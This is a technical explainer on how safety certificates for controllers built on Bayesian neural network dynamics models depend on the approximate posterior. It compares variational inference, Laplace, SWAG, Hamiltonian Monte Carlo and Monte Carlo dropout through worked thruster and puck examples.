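# How closed-loop safety certificates depend on the approximate Bayesian inference method

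## What does a certified reach probability claim?

A closed loop is a system in which a controller observes the state, acts, and observes the resulting state. Examples include a thermostat heating a room and an autopilot flying an aircraft. Before using a controller near people or costly equipment, an engineer wants a guarantee about which states the system will reach, which requires a mathematical description of how the system responds to actions. When physics does not provide one, engineers often use a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Anything proved with a dynamics model applies directly only to the model. The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, may behave differently.

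Limited data are consistent with many candidate models. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, so it represents the whole range of candidates and how plausible each one is. With a BNN as the dynamics model, a safety guarantee is a bound on a probability, for example that the model reaches the goal safely from a given starting state, under a given controller, with probability at least 0.8. For networks of useful size, nobody can compute the required distribution over weights exactly. Approximate inference methods produce different approximations of it from the same data, and the guarantee covers only the approximation used to calculate it.

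*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute such guarantees over many time steps. The journal version, published under the same title in 2024, has the same definitions and theorem. The main test problem is a puck that has to slide across a plane to a goal region without touching obstacles. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, and the controller sets the force in each direction.

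### The learned model

Write $x_k$ for the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ for the action and $\pi_k$ for the controller's rule at that step. The model is

$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k),$$

where $f^w$ is a neural network with weights $w$ and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The controller is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise and from uncertainty about $w$.

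That uncertainty starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D \mid w)$ is the probability (strictly, the density) of the recorded transitions $\mathcal D$ if $w$ were the right weights; with Gaussian noise, it is high for weights whose predictions fall close to the observed next states. Bayes' rule combines the two into the exact posterior:

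$$p(w \mid \mathcal D) = \frac{p(\mathcal D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The denominator is an integral over all possible weight vectors, and it has no closed form because the network is nonlinear. The usual solution is to replace the exact posterior with an approximate posterior $q(w)$, a simpler distribution fitted to it. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) does this, with an independent Gaussian prior on every weight. Wicker and colleagues obtain their approximate posterior by variational inference, which picks the member of a simple family closest to the exact posterior, or by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a long random walk through weight space.

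To predict, one averages over the weights and adds the noise. The result is the predictive distribution of the next state $\bar x$:

$$p_q(\bar x \mid x, u) = \int \mathcal N\big(\bar x \mid f^w(x,u),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, q(w)\, dw.$$

In any one coordinate, the variance of the predictive distribution is $\sigma^2$ plus the variance of the network's output when $w$ is drawn from $q$. The second term is epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to limited data), and it comes entirely from $q$. Two inference methods can find the same best-fitting weights and still give predictive distributions of quite different widths.

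Wicker and colleagues use the symbol for the exact posterior throughout their formulas, but they note that the predictive distribution depends on the inference method and that their results "are valid w.r.t. a specific BNN posterior". In an earlier conference paper, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues state that the bounds are "valid only for a specifically trained BNN".

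A second modelling choice is that the certified model draws a fresh $w$ from the posterior at every time step instead of keeping the weights fixed along a trajectory. For finite ensembles of models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) calls re-drawing at each step TS1 and keeping one model for the whole trial TS∞, and it motivates TS∞ by the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. Wicker and colleagues describe re-drawing as common in the literature and cite Depeweg and colleagues for it, although the roll-out procedure that Depeweg and colleagues print draws one weight vector per simulated trajectory. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, also keep the weights fixed. They argue that PILCO, an earlier policy-search algorithm built on Gaussian processes,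 underestimates uncertainty about future states because it ignores the correlation between one step's model error and the next.

A reach probability can be much higher or lower depending on whether the weights are drawn once per trajectory or redrawn at every step. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two models, one in which the system drifts one unit left per step and one in which it drifts one unit right, with a cliff ten units to the right and ten steps to go. Half of the trajectories go over the cliff if the weights stay fixed, but only one in 1,024 does if they are redrawn at every step, because the drifts mostly cancel. The effect reverses if half of the plausible weights crash the system at any step and the other half never do. The probability of surviving ten steps is then one half with fixed weights and one in 1,024 with redrawn weights. A certified reach probability therefore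 applies to a particular random process built from the posterior, which differs from the process assumed by a user who thinks of the plant as having one fixed but unknown set of dynamics.

### The reach-avoid probability

Let $G$ be the goal region and $S$ the safe region outside it; every other state counts as unsafe. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of entering the goal within a time limit of $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe region:

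$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = \Pr\big(x_k \in G \text{ for some } k \le N, \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\big).$$

Simulation gives an estimate of this number. For a proof it helps to work backwards from the deadline. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success for a system that is in state $x$ at step $k$. At the deadline, success means being in the goal, so $V_N(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x)$, which is 1 inside $G$ and 0 elsewhere. Before the deadline,

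$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x) \int V_{k+1}(\bar x)\; p_q\big(\bar x \mid x, \pi_k(x)\big)\, d\bar x.$$

A state in the goal has value 1, an unsafe state has value 0, and a safe state has the average value of the states the model may move to next. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that $V_0(x_0)$ equals the reach-avoid probability.

For example, suppose that from anywhere in the safe region the model enters the goal with probability 0.6, stays in the safe region with probability 0.3 and hits an obstacle with probability 0.1. The value of a safe state is 0 with no steps left, 0.6 with one, $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$ with two and $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.78 = 0.834$ with three. All three transition probabilities come from the predictive distribution, and the recursion uses them again at every step.

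For a real BNN, neither the integral nor the values have a closed form, so certification computes a guaranteed lower bound on $V$ instead of $V$ itself.

### Bounding it from below

The method divides the safe and goal regions into small cells. For each cell $c$ and time step $k$, it computes a number $K_k(c)$ that is a lower bound on $V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell. At the deadline, $K_N(c)$ is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for the rest. The method then works backward in time, and the harder part is computing $K_k$ from $K_{k+1}$.

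Suppose the numbers $K_{k+1}$ are in hand. Fix a cell $c$ in the safe region and a target value $t$, and ask which weight vectors are good enough for that cell. A weight vector qualifies if, from every state in $c$ and for every noise value up to a cutoff $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, the network's prediction lands in a cell whose $K_{k+1}$ is at least $t$. Call the set of qualifying weights $H$. Then

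$$K_k(c) = t \cdot \eta^n \int_H q(w)\, dw$$

is a valid lower bound, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions and $\eta$ is the probability that one coordinate of the noise stays within the cutoff. (Wicker and colleagues set $\eta = 0.99$, so for the four-dimensional puck $\eta^n$ is about 0.96.) Their general version sorts the weights into several bands of target value and adds up the contributions.

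The proof starts from the integral that defines $V_k$ and applies three steps, none of which can raise its value. It first discards all noise beyond the cutoff, which is safe because the values being averaged are non-negative. It then replaces $V_{k+1}$ by its lowest value over the remaining noise. For weights in $H$, that value is at least $t$, because $K_{k+1}$ already lies below $V_{k+1}$. Finally, it discards every weight vector outside $H$, which leaves the formula.

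Finding all of $H$ is intractable, but part of it will do, since a smaller set only gives a smaller bound. The search for that part adapts a technique from Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, who had used it to certify single predictions against small changes in the input. For each cell and time step it runs as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the approximate posterior and widen it into a box by allowing every weight a margin on either side.
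2. Push the whole cell, the controller's possible actions in that cell and the whole weight box through the network together, using interval arithmetic. The product of two numbers confined to intervals takes its extremes at the corners, and the usual activation functions are monotonic, so each layer yields an interval certain to contain the true output.
3. Widen the resulting output box by the noise cutoff. Accept the weight box if every cell the output box touches has a next-step value of at least $t$.
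4. After many draws, make the accepted boxes disjoint, so that no weight counts twice, and integrate the posterior over them.

When $q$ is a Gaussian with independent weights, step 4 has an exact formula. The probability that weight $j$, with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\Sigma_j$, lies between $l_j$ and $h_j$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right)\right],$$

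where erf is the standard error function, and the mass of a box is the product of these over all weights. For other posteriors, including the sample sets that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces, Wicker and colleagues point to Monte Carlo or numerical integration. A Monte Carlo estimate carries sampling error, so there the reported number is a strict lower bound only if one treats the finite set of samples as the posterior itself and counts how many fall inside the accepted boxes.

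The amount of computation grows quickly with dimension, because cutting each of $n$ state dimensions into $m$ pieces gives $m^n$ cells to process at each step. Certifying the puck over 50 time steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor cores, for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

The approximate posterior enters this computation in four places. It defines the predictive distribution, and therefore the quantity $V$ that the method is meant to bound. Step 1 draws samples from it, and step 4 integrates it. It also affects the next-step values $K_{k+1}$, which the same procedure produced one step earlier in the calculation.

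The draws matter least for the meaning of the result. If someone placed the boxes using a different distribution but still integrated $q$ over them, the result would still be a valid bound for $q$, though perhaps a lower one. Changing the distribution inside the integral changes which model the bound is about. This change also affects earlier time steps through the next-step values. A new posterior changes the value of every cell near the goal, and those values determine which weights are good enough for cells farther away. The full set $H$ is the same for every posterior only at the last step before the deadline, when the next-step values are all 1 or 0.

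### One step under two posteriors

That last step is therefore a good place to watch the posterior act on its own. Take a system with one state coordinate and one uncertain weight. The controller pushes with unit force and the model is

$$x_1 = x_0 + w + v.$$

The starting cell runs from 0 to 0.1 and the goal from 0.75 to 1.35. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0194, so that it stays within 0.05 of zero with probability 0.99.

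A weight is safe if it brings every starting point in the cell into the goal for every noise value between −0.05 and 0.05. The worst case on the low side starts at 0 with noise of −0.05, which requires $w \ge 0.8$. The worst case on the high side starts at 0.1 with noise of +0.05, which requires $w \le 1.2$. The safe weights are therefore those from 0.8 to 1.2, and this interval does not depend on the posterior.

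Suppose two inference methods both return Gaussians with a mean of 1, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second has 0.2.

| | Narrow posterior | Wide posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $w$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mass on the safe weights | 0.954 | 0.683 |
| Certified lower bound (mass × 0.99) | 0.945 | 0.676 |
| Model's true reach probability, worst start in the cell | 0.993 | 0.853 |

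The narrow posterior gets a certificate of 0.945 and the wide one gets 0.676, although the data, controller, goal and safe weights are identical. Part of that difference is a real difference in predicted risk, since the wide posterior gives a higher chance of missing the goal (bottom row). The rest comes from slack, the model's true reach-avoid probability minus the certified lower bound, which is about 0.05 for the narrow posterior and 0.18 for the wide one. The certificate also depends on the posterior's mean. A posterior with standard deviation 0.1 and mean 0.9 puts 0.840 of its mass on the safe weights and gets a certificate of 0.832. If reaching the goal took two such steps in a row, the bounds would multiply, giving 0.893 for the narrow posterior and 0.457 for the wide one.

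### Proved and unproved statements

Three different statements are easy to run together when someone reports that a controller "reaches the goal with probability at least 0.945".

Strictly, a certificate guarantees only that, for every starting state in the cell, the model's reach-avoid probability under the approximate posterior $q$ is at least $K_0(c)$. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of $q$. If one shrank the narrow posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 without collecting new observations, the certificate would rise to 0.99 and still be correct.

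A certificate computed from the approximate posterior $q$ need not hold under the exact posterior. Suppose that the wide Gaussian in the example is the exact posterior and that the inference method returned the narrow one. The certificate is then 0.945, but the reach probability from the worst start is 0.853 under the exact posterior, so the certificate is not a valid lower bound. With the roles reversed, the certificate of 0.676 would be a valid lower bound on the exact value of 0.993, but only because the approximation happened to overestimate the uncertainty. The opposite error is the greater concern, since *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of neural network certification, notes that standard Bayesian inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. Extending a certificate to the exact posterior would require a bound on how far $q$ is from it, which the algorithm neither computes nor uses.

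Even the exact posterior would not determine what the plant will do, because it is exact only relative to a chosen prior, network and noise model, any of which may be wrong. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) similarly notes that Bayesian guarantees in general concern how accurately one estimates the posterior, and do not ensure performance on data outside the sample. Depeweg and colleagues use separate notation for the true dynamics and the learned approximation, and say that the agent solves its control problem as if the approximation were the truth. They also give a reason why the form used in the certified model can be too simple. Noise added to the network's output captures only limited kinds of randomness. A model of a boat in unmeasured gusts of wind, for example, may need a random input that passes through the network along with the state.

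Even with the right noise model, the certified number does not predict how often the plant will succeed. The plant in the example has one actual value of $w$. If it is 1, the system reaches the goal practically every time from anywhere in the cell, under either certificate. If it is 0.7, a run starting at 0 arrives at about 0.70 and reaches the goal roughly once in 200 attempts. That value of $w$ is three standard deviations from the mean of the narrow posterior and one and a half from that of the wide one. Neither success rate is close to 0.945 or 0.676, because most of the randomness behind those two numbers is uncertainty about $w$, and $w$ stays the same when the run is repeated on the same plant.

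## How do the inference methods turn the same data into different posteriors?

The one-step example compared a narrow posterior with a wide one without deriving either. Differences like this come from the inference method, and a two-weight model is enough to show how.

A cart has two thrusters whose strengths differ a little from the manufacturer's ratings, by unknown errors $w_1$ and $w_2$. In one time step, the thruster settings $u_1$ and $u_2$ move the cart by the distance the ratings imply, plus $w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$, plus noise. Under the prior, the two errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1.9. In every recorded run, the operator fired the thrusters against each other ($u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = -1$), so the recordings contain information about $w_1 - w_2$ but none about $w_1 + w_2$.

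Suppose there are enough runs to cut the variance of the difference from 3.8 to 0.2. The exact posterior is then Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the sum is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$, unchanged by the data, and the variance of the difference is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. A controller that fires both thrusters forward depends on the sum, while one that repeats the operator's manoeuvre depends on the difference. Because the model is linear and Gaussian, each method can be checked against the exact posterior.

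### Mean-field variational inference

In variational inference (VI), the closest member $q$ of the chosen family is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the exact posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid\mathcal D)\big) = \int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\,dw.$$

Nobody can evaluate this directly, because it contains the intractable $p(\mathcal D)$. The way round it, which Ober (2022) derives in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, is the identity

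$$\log p(\mathcal D) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\mathcal D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the prior, the likelihood and $q$. Its first term is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, and its second term subtracts a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior.

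The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which the weights are independent and each weight $w_j$ has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A training step draws standard normal numbers $\epsilon_j$, sets $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, estimates the ELBO on a small batch of data, and follows its gradient with respect to the means and standard deviations. Learning both a mean and a standard deviation for each weight doubles the number of parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

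For the thrusters one can solve the problem by hand. Write $\Lambda$ for the inverse of the exact covariance matrix and $s_j$ for the variance that $q$ gives to weight $j$. Apart from a constant, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j \big(\Lambda_{jj}s_j - \log s_j\big),$$

which is smallest at $s_j = 1/\Lambda_{jj}$. Here $\Lambda_{jj} = 1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.26$, so each weight gets a variance of 0.19 in place of 1. That is the variance one weight would have if somebody revealed the exact value of the other. With no correlation between the weights, the sum and the difference both have a variance of 0.38.

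The mean-field posterior therefore makes the sum's variance ten times too small, even though the recordings contain no information about the sum. It makes the difference's variance nearly twice what it should be. Ignoring noise, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.695 that firing both thrusters forward moves the cart to within 2 units of the predicted position, while the mean-field posterior gives 0.999. When the thrusters fire in opposite directions and the margin is 1 unit, the exact probability is 0.975 and the mean-field probability is 0.895. The same approximation can make one manoeuvre look safer than it is and another look more dangerous.

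The direction of the divergence explains the shrinkage. The integral averages over $q$, so it becomes very large if $q$ puts probability where the exact posterior has almost none, but a region that the exact posterior covers and $q$ leaves out adds nothing. Because the exact posterior is a thin diagonal ridge, an ellipse with its axes parallel to the coordinate axes has to shrink until it fits inside. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the exact posterior, would keep each weight's variance at 1 and give the sum and difference a variance of 2 each. The variances of the sum and difference would both still be wrong, since two independent weights always give their sum and difference the same variance. This method would also require averages over the exact posterior, which is intractable.

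Richer families of approximate posteriors can keep the correlations between weights. Ober fitted a linear regression with 12 bump-shaped features, using both a mean-field Gaussian and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The full-covariance Gaussian recovered the exact posterior and the prior's true standard deviation, 0.155, while the mean-field Gaussian put that standard deviation at 0.092. This bias matters because the prior is sometimes chosen by maximising the ELBO. A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it becomes very large for big networks. A diagonal covariance plus a low-rank term is smaller and still keeps some of the correlations.

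In practice, a more flexible family does not always give a better approximation. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) fitted several such families to a ten-weight regression whose exact posterior they knew. The divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was 3.19 for mean-field, 1.70 with one shared direction, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten. The family with four shared directions includes every mean-field Gaussian, so its best member by VI's objective cannot be worse than the best mean-field Gaussian. Either the optimiser missed that member, or the divergence is higher because it is measured in the opposite direction to the one VI minimises.

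Users also adjust the objective. According to Ober, most practical work on Bayesian neural networks needs such an adjustment, which for VI means multiplying the KL penalty by a factor below 1. The ELBO is then no longer a valid bound on $\log p(\mathcal D)$. A factor of 0.1 gives the same fitted posterior as counting every observation ten times, so it narrows the posterior without new data.

### Gaussians from curvature and from the training path

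The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Training with a penalty on large weights finds the point $\hat w$ where the posterior density is highest. The slope of the log density is zero there, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only a constant and a curvature term:

$$\log p(w\mid\mathcal D) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat w$. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The method assumes, in effect, that the curvature at the peak holds everywhere.

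For the thrusters it does, and the Laplace approximation is exact, with variances of 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. But this requires the whole matrix $H$, which, like a full covariance, has an entry for every pair of weights. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes the common shortcuts. The Gauss–Newton approximation omits the network's second derivatives. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps blocks along the diagonal of $H$ and treats the rest as zero. Keeping only the diagonal would give each thruster weight a variance of $1/5.26 = 0.19$, the same as mean-field. KFAC would also lose the correlation if the two weights were in different blocks.

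Small dynamics models do not need the shortcuts. A network for the sliding puck with six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs has about 550 weights, so the full matrix has about 300,000 entries. Using the full matrix makes certification harder, however, because the exact formula for the probability mass of a weight box does not apply when the weights are correlated.

There are two ways to turn the Laplace posterior into predictions. The sampled version draws weight vectors from the Gaussian and runs each one through the network. The linearised version replaces the network by its tangent at the trained weights,

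$$f^w(x,u) \approx f^{\hat w}(x,u) + J\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The predictive distribution is then a Gaussian with covariance $JH^{-1}J^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and no sampling is necessary. For the thrusters, which are linear in the weights already, the two versions agree. They can disagree badly when a hidden unit is switched off. Take a unit with output $\max(0, a)$, where under the posterior $a$ has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The tangent is flat, so the linearised version gives the output no spread at all. In the sampled version the unit switches on in 16% of draws, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.26.

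Wicker and colleagues' certification method propagates boxes of weights through the actual network, so it applies to the sampled version. A bound for the linearised version would concern a different model. Rodemann and colleagues' method approximates the predictive distribution directly, by refitting the model on its own predictions. It produces no distribution over weights, so the certification method would have nothing to integrate over the boxes.

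SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging Gaussian) estimates the posterior from the optimiser's path, without second derivatives. It records snapshots of the weights late in training, with the learning rate kept high enough that the weights keep moving. The average of the snapshots becomes the mean of a Gaussian, and their scatter supplies the covariance, usually as a diagonal part combined with a few shared directions. SWAG assumes that the weights move most in directions where the posterior is wide, which is false for the thruster recordings. Each run used $u = (1, -1)$, so the data only produce gradients along the difference between the weights. The difference keeps moving while the sum settles, so the snapshots have no scatter in the sum, even though its exact variance is 3.8. The diagonal part of the covariance ignores correlations and so restores some variance in the sum, but the amount depends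 on the learning rate.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) fits no formula. It produces a list of weight vectors by simulating a frictionless ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal D\mid w) - \log p(w).$$

Low ground is where the posterior density is high. The missing constant $p(\mathcal D)$ would only raise the whole landscape, so it is not needed. Each round has three parts:

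1. Give the ball a fresh random momentum $r$, with an independent standard normal component for every weight.
2. Follow the motion for $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. One step is a half-update of the momentum, a full update of the weights and another half-update of the momentum:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

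3. Compare the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac12\|r\|^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}}\big)$; otherwise add the old weights to the list again.

An exact simulation would conserve energy, so the accept-or-reject rule would accept every proposal. With a finite step size, the rule corrects for the simulation's error and makes the list of samples follow the exact posterior in the long run.

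Suppose the chain for the thrusters is one unit above the posterior mean in both weights and draws the momentum (0.5, −0.5). One leapfrog step of size 0.2 moves it to 1.09 and 0.89 above the mean. The energy rises from 0.776 to 0.786, so the acceptance probability is 0.99.

The narrow direction of the ridge limits the step size. The posterior's standard deviation across the ridge is 0.32, and with steps longer than twice that, about 0.63, the simulated energy grows without limit and the accept-or-reject rule rejects nearly every proposal. The long direction determines how many steps a round needs. At a step size of 0.2, moving from the middle of the ridge towards its end takes about 11 steps. Each step needs a gradient over the full dataset, so one entry in the list takes about 11 passes through the data. Variants that use small batches and skip the accept-or-reject rule need less computation,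 but Ober points out that they lose HMC's theoretical guarantee.

The list of draws reproduces the correlation between the thrusters without anyone having to specify a family of distributions. Because the list is finite, its estimates have sampling error. A hundred independent draws estimate the sum's variance of 3.8 with a standard error of about 0.54, and successive draws from a chain are usually not independent. Ober adds that in practice it is very difficult to tell whether a chain has converged.

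### A posterior with two peaks

The thruster posterior has a single peak, which favours the Laplace approximation. Now suppose a cart has one thruster and a sensor that recorded how far the cart moved but not in which direction. Thruster strengths of 3 and −3 then explain the data equally well. Let the exact posterior be an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

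A single Gaussian on one peak has a KL divergence of $\log 2 = 0.69$, because wherever it has mass the exact density is half as high. A wide Gaussian with the correct overall mean and variance has a divergence of about 5.8, because much of its mass lies in the empty region between the peaks. VI therefore keeps one peak, and which one depends on where the optimiser started. The Laplace approximation keeps whichever peak training found. According to *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (Erdogan, 2025), Laplace also captures only one peak in neural networks, and methods based on the KL divergence often collapse to one. HMC can in principle visit both peaks, but here a chain would cross the gap only about once in 30 million rounds.

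If the goal lies to the right of the cart, the exact posterior gives a probability of about one half that firing the thruster moves the cart towards the goal. The one-peak approximation gives a probability of nearly 0 or nearly 1, depending on which peak it fits. A certificate computed on the favourable peak could be close to 1.

Missing a peak matters, though, only if its weights predict different motion from the peaks that the approximation covers. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with the weights attached to them, leaves its predictions unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has about $3\times10^{64}$ equivalent arrangements. An approximation that covers just one of these arrangements gives the same predictive distribution as one that covers them all.

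### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step the software switches off a random selection of units, each with a fixed probability called the dropout rate. Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) keeps doing this when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write the random weight matrix of layer $i$ as

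$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, \dots),$$

where $M_i$ holds the trained weights and each $z_{i,j}$ is 0 if the unit is dropped and 1 otherwise. A zero deletes a column of the matrix, and with it everything that unit passes on. To predict, one runs the network $T$ times with fresh random masks. The average of the outputs is the predicted mean, and their sample variance plus the noise variance is the predicted variance.

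The spread comes from the masks, and it behaves quite differently from the spread of a Gaussian posterior. Consider one unit that contributes $m$ to the output when it is on, with a dropout rate of 0.1. Its mean contribution is $0.9m$ and its variance is $0.1 \times 0.9\,m^2$, so

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}}{0.9} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}} \approx 0.33.$$

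More data can change $m$, but the ratio stays at 0.33 as long as the rate is unchanged. In a well-behaved Bayesian model whose data determine its parameters, the posterior variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ observations, so four times the data halves the standard deviation.

MCD puts all its probability for the two thrusters on four points: both weights at their trained values, either one at zero, or both at zero. The sum and the difference have equal variances, as under mean-field VI, but these variances now depend on the trained values. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, gives an explicit solution for the trained weights in linear regression. For the thruster recordings and a dropout rate of 0.1, this solution makes both variances 0.18 if the recorded difference averages 2, 0.71 if it averages 4, and zero if it averages zero. The exact variances are 3.8 for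 the sum and 0.2 for the difference in all three cases. With unlimited data and an average of 2, the exact variance of the difference would go to zero, but MCD's would be 0.20.

The next table sets the methods side by side for the two-thruster posterior. All of them also need a prior and a noise level.

| Method | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | Output | What else the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
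| Exact posterior | 3.8 | 0.2 | Density | – |
| Mean-field VI | 0.38 | 0.38 | Density | Weight of the KL penalty, optimiser |
| Laplace, full curvature | 3.8 | 0.2 | Density | Which parts of the curvature to keep |
| SWAG | Depends on learning rate | Depends on learning rate | Density | Learning rate, number of snapshots |
| HMC, long run | 3.8 | 0.2 | List of samples | Step size, steps per round, length of chain |
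| MCD, rate 0.1, average difference 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Finite set of points, sampled at random | Dropout rate |

Certification by weight boxes is difficult when the posterior is a finite set of points. A small box around a sampled weight vector usually contains only one dropout mask, and in a layer of 50 units with a dropout rate of 0.1, even the most likely mask, which keeps every unit on, has a probability of only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. To also cover the version with one unit dropped, the box would have to extend from zero to the trained value for every weight attached to that unit.

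In most applications, people set the dropout rate by convention, often to 0.5, or by grid search, according to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021). *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search to tune its classifier of light from astronomical objects. Accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the paper used 12.5%. Across that range, the relative spread of a single unit rises from 0.29 to 0.47. Tuning for accuracy can therefore leave the width of the posterior loosely determined, even though a certificate depends on that width.

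### Is dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training is a form of variational inference. The usual training loss, with its penalty on large weights, matches a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO when $q$ is the distribution over masked weight matrices and the model is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions. The size of the weight penalty then corresponds to a particular prior and noise level. If so, any network trained with dropout already has an approximate posterior, with no change to the model and no extra parameters. In their example using atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, ordinary dropout and MCD gave equally absurd predictions far beyond the end of the data, but only MCD's came with a wide band of uncertainty.

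*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) accepts the interpretation of dropout as variational inference, with the trained weights as variational parameters, but notes that the user chooses a fixed dropout rate. Most of the criticism starts from this fixed rate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that copying every record in a dataset does not change the dropout distribution. The training loss is an average over records, so copying them does not move its minimum, and the dropout masks do not depend on the data. A Bayesian posterior would narrow if it received the same evidence many times as independent observations, but an agent that relies on dropout cannot distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones.

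Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived, and it does assume that the weight penalty stays fixed as the dataset grows. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty should shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Correcting for this would shift the trained weights a little but leave the mask probabilities unchanged, so the ratio for a single unit would still be 0.33.

Le Folgoc and colleagues object to the shape of MCD's posterior. In their ten-weight regression, it consists of $2^{10} = 1024$ functions, none of which is the true function, so the true function has probability zero. The points always lie at the trained weights and at the positions reached by setting some of those weights to zero, so MCD produces many peaks even when the exact posterior has one. It also cannot represent two peaks that the exact posterior does have. For the thruster of unknown direction, it could put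 a point at 3, but its only other point would be at 0, where the exact posterior has almost no mass. They propose that dropout instead changes the model by adding an on–off switch to each weight, with a prior probability, and then draws the switches from that prior without updating them on the data.

Like dropout, any finite list of samples, including one from HMC, gives the true weights probability zero, which weakens the zero-probability argument. But a longer HMC list fills in the gaps, whereas more dropout passes only revisit the same points. Changing the model does not necessarily make dropout non-Bayesian. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) shows that multiplicative noise on the units is exactly equivalent to a particular prior on the weights, one that lets whole units shrink together. In this Bayesian interpretation, the noise belongs to the prior and the masks are not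 a posterior.

The variational reading also has a technical problem. A distribution made of isolated points has no finite KL divergence to a continuous prior, so the ELBO that dropout supposedly maximises is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that as the Gaussians' width goes to zero, the divergence grows without limit, but the growing part does not depend on the trained weights, and subtracting it leaves a well-defined objective in the limit. Putting both distributions on a fine grid instead leads to the same limit. This objective is sound enough to train with, but without the subtracted part it no longer bounds $\log p(\mathcal D)$, and Hron and colleagues leave open whether optimising it gives a sensible approximation of the exact posterior.

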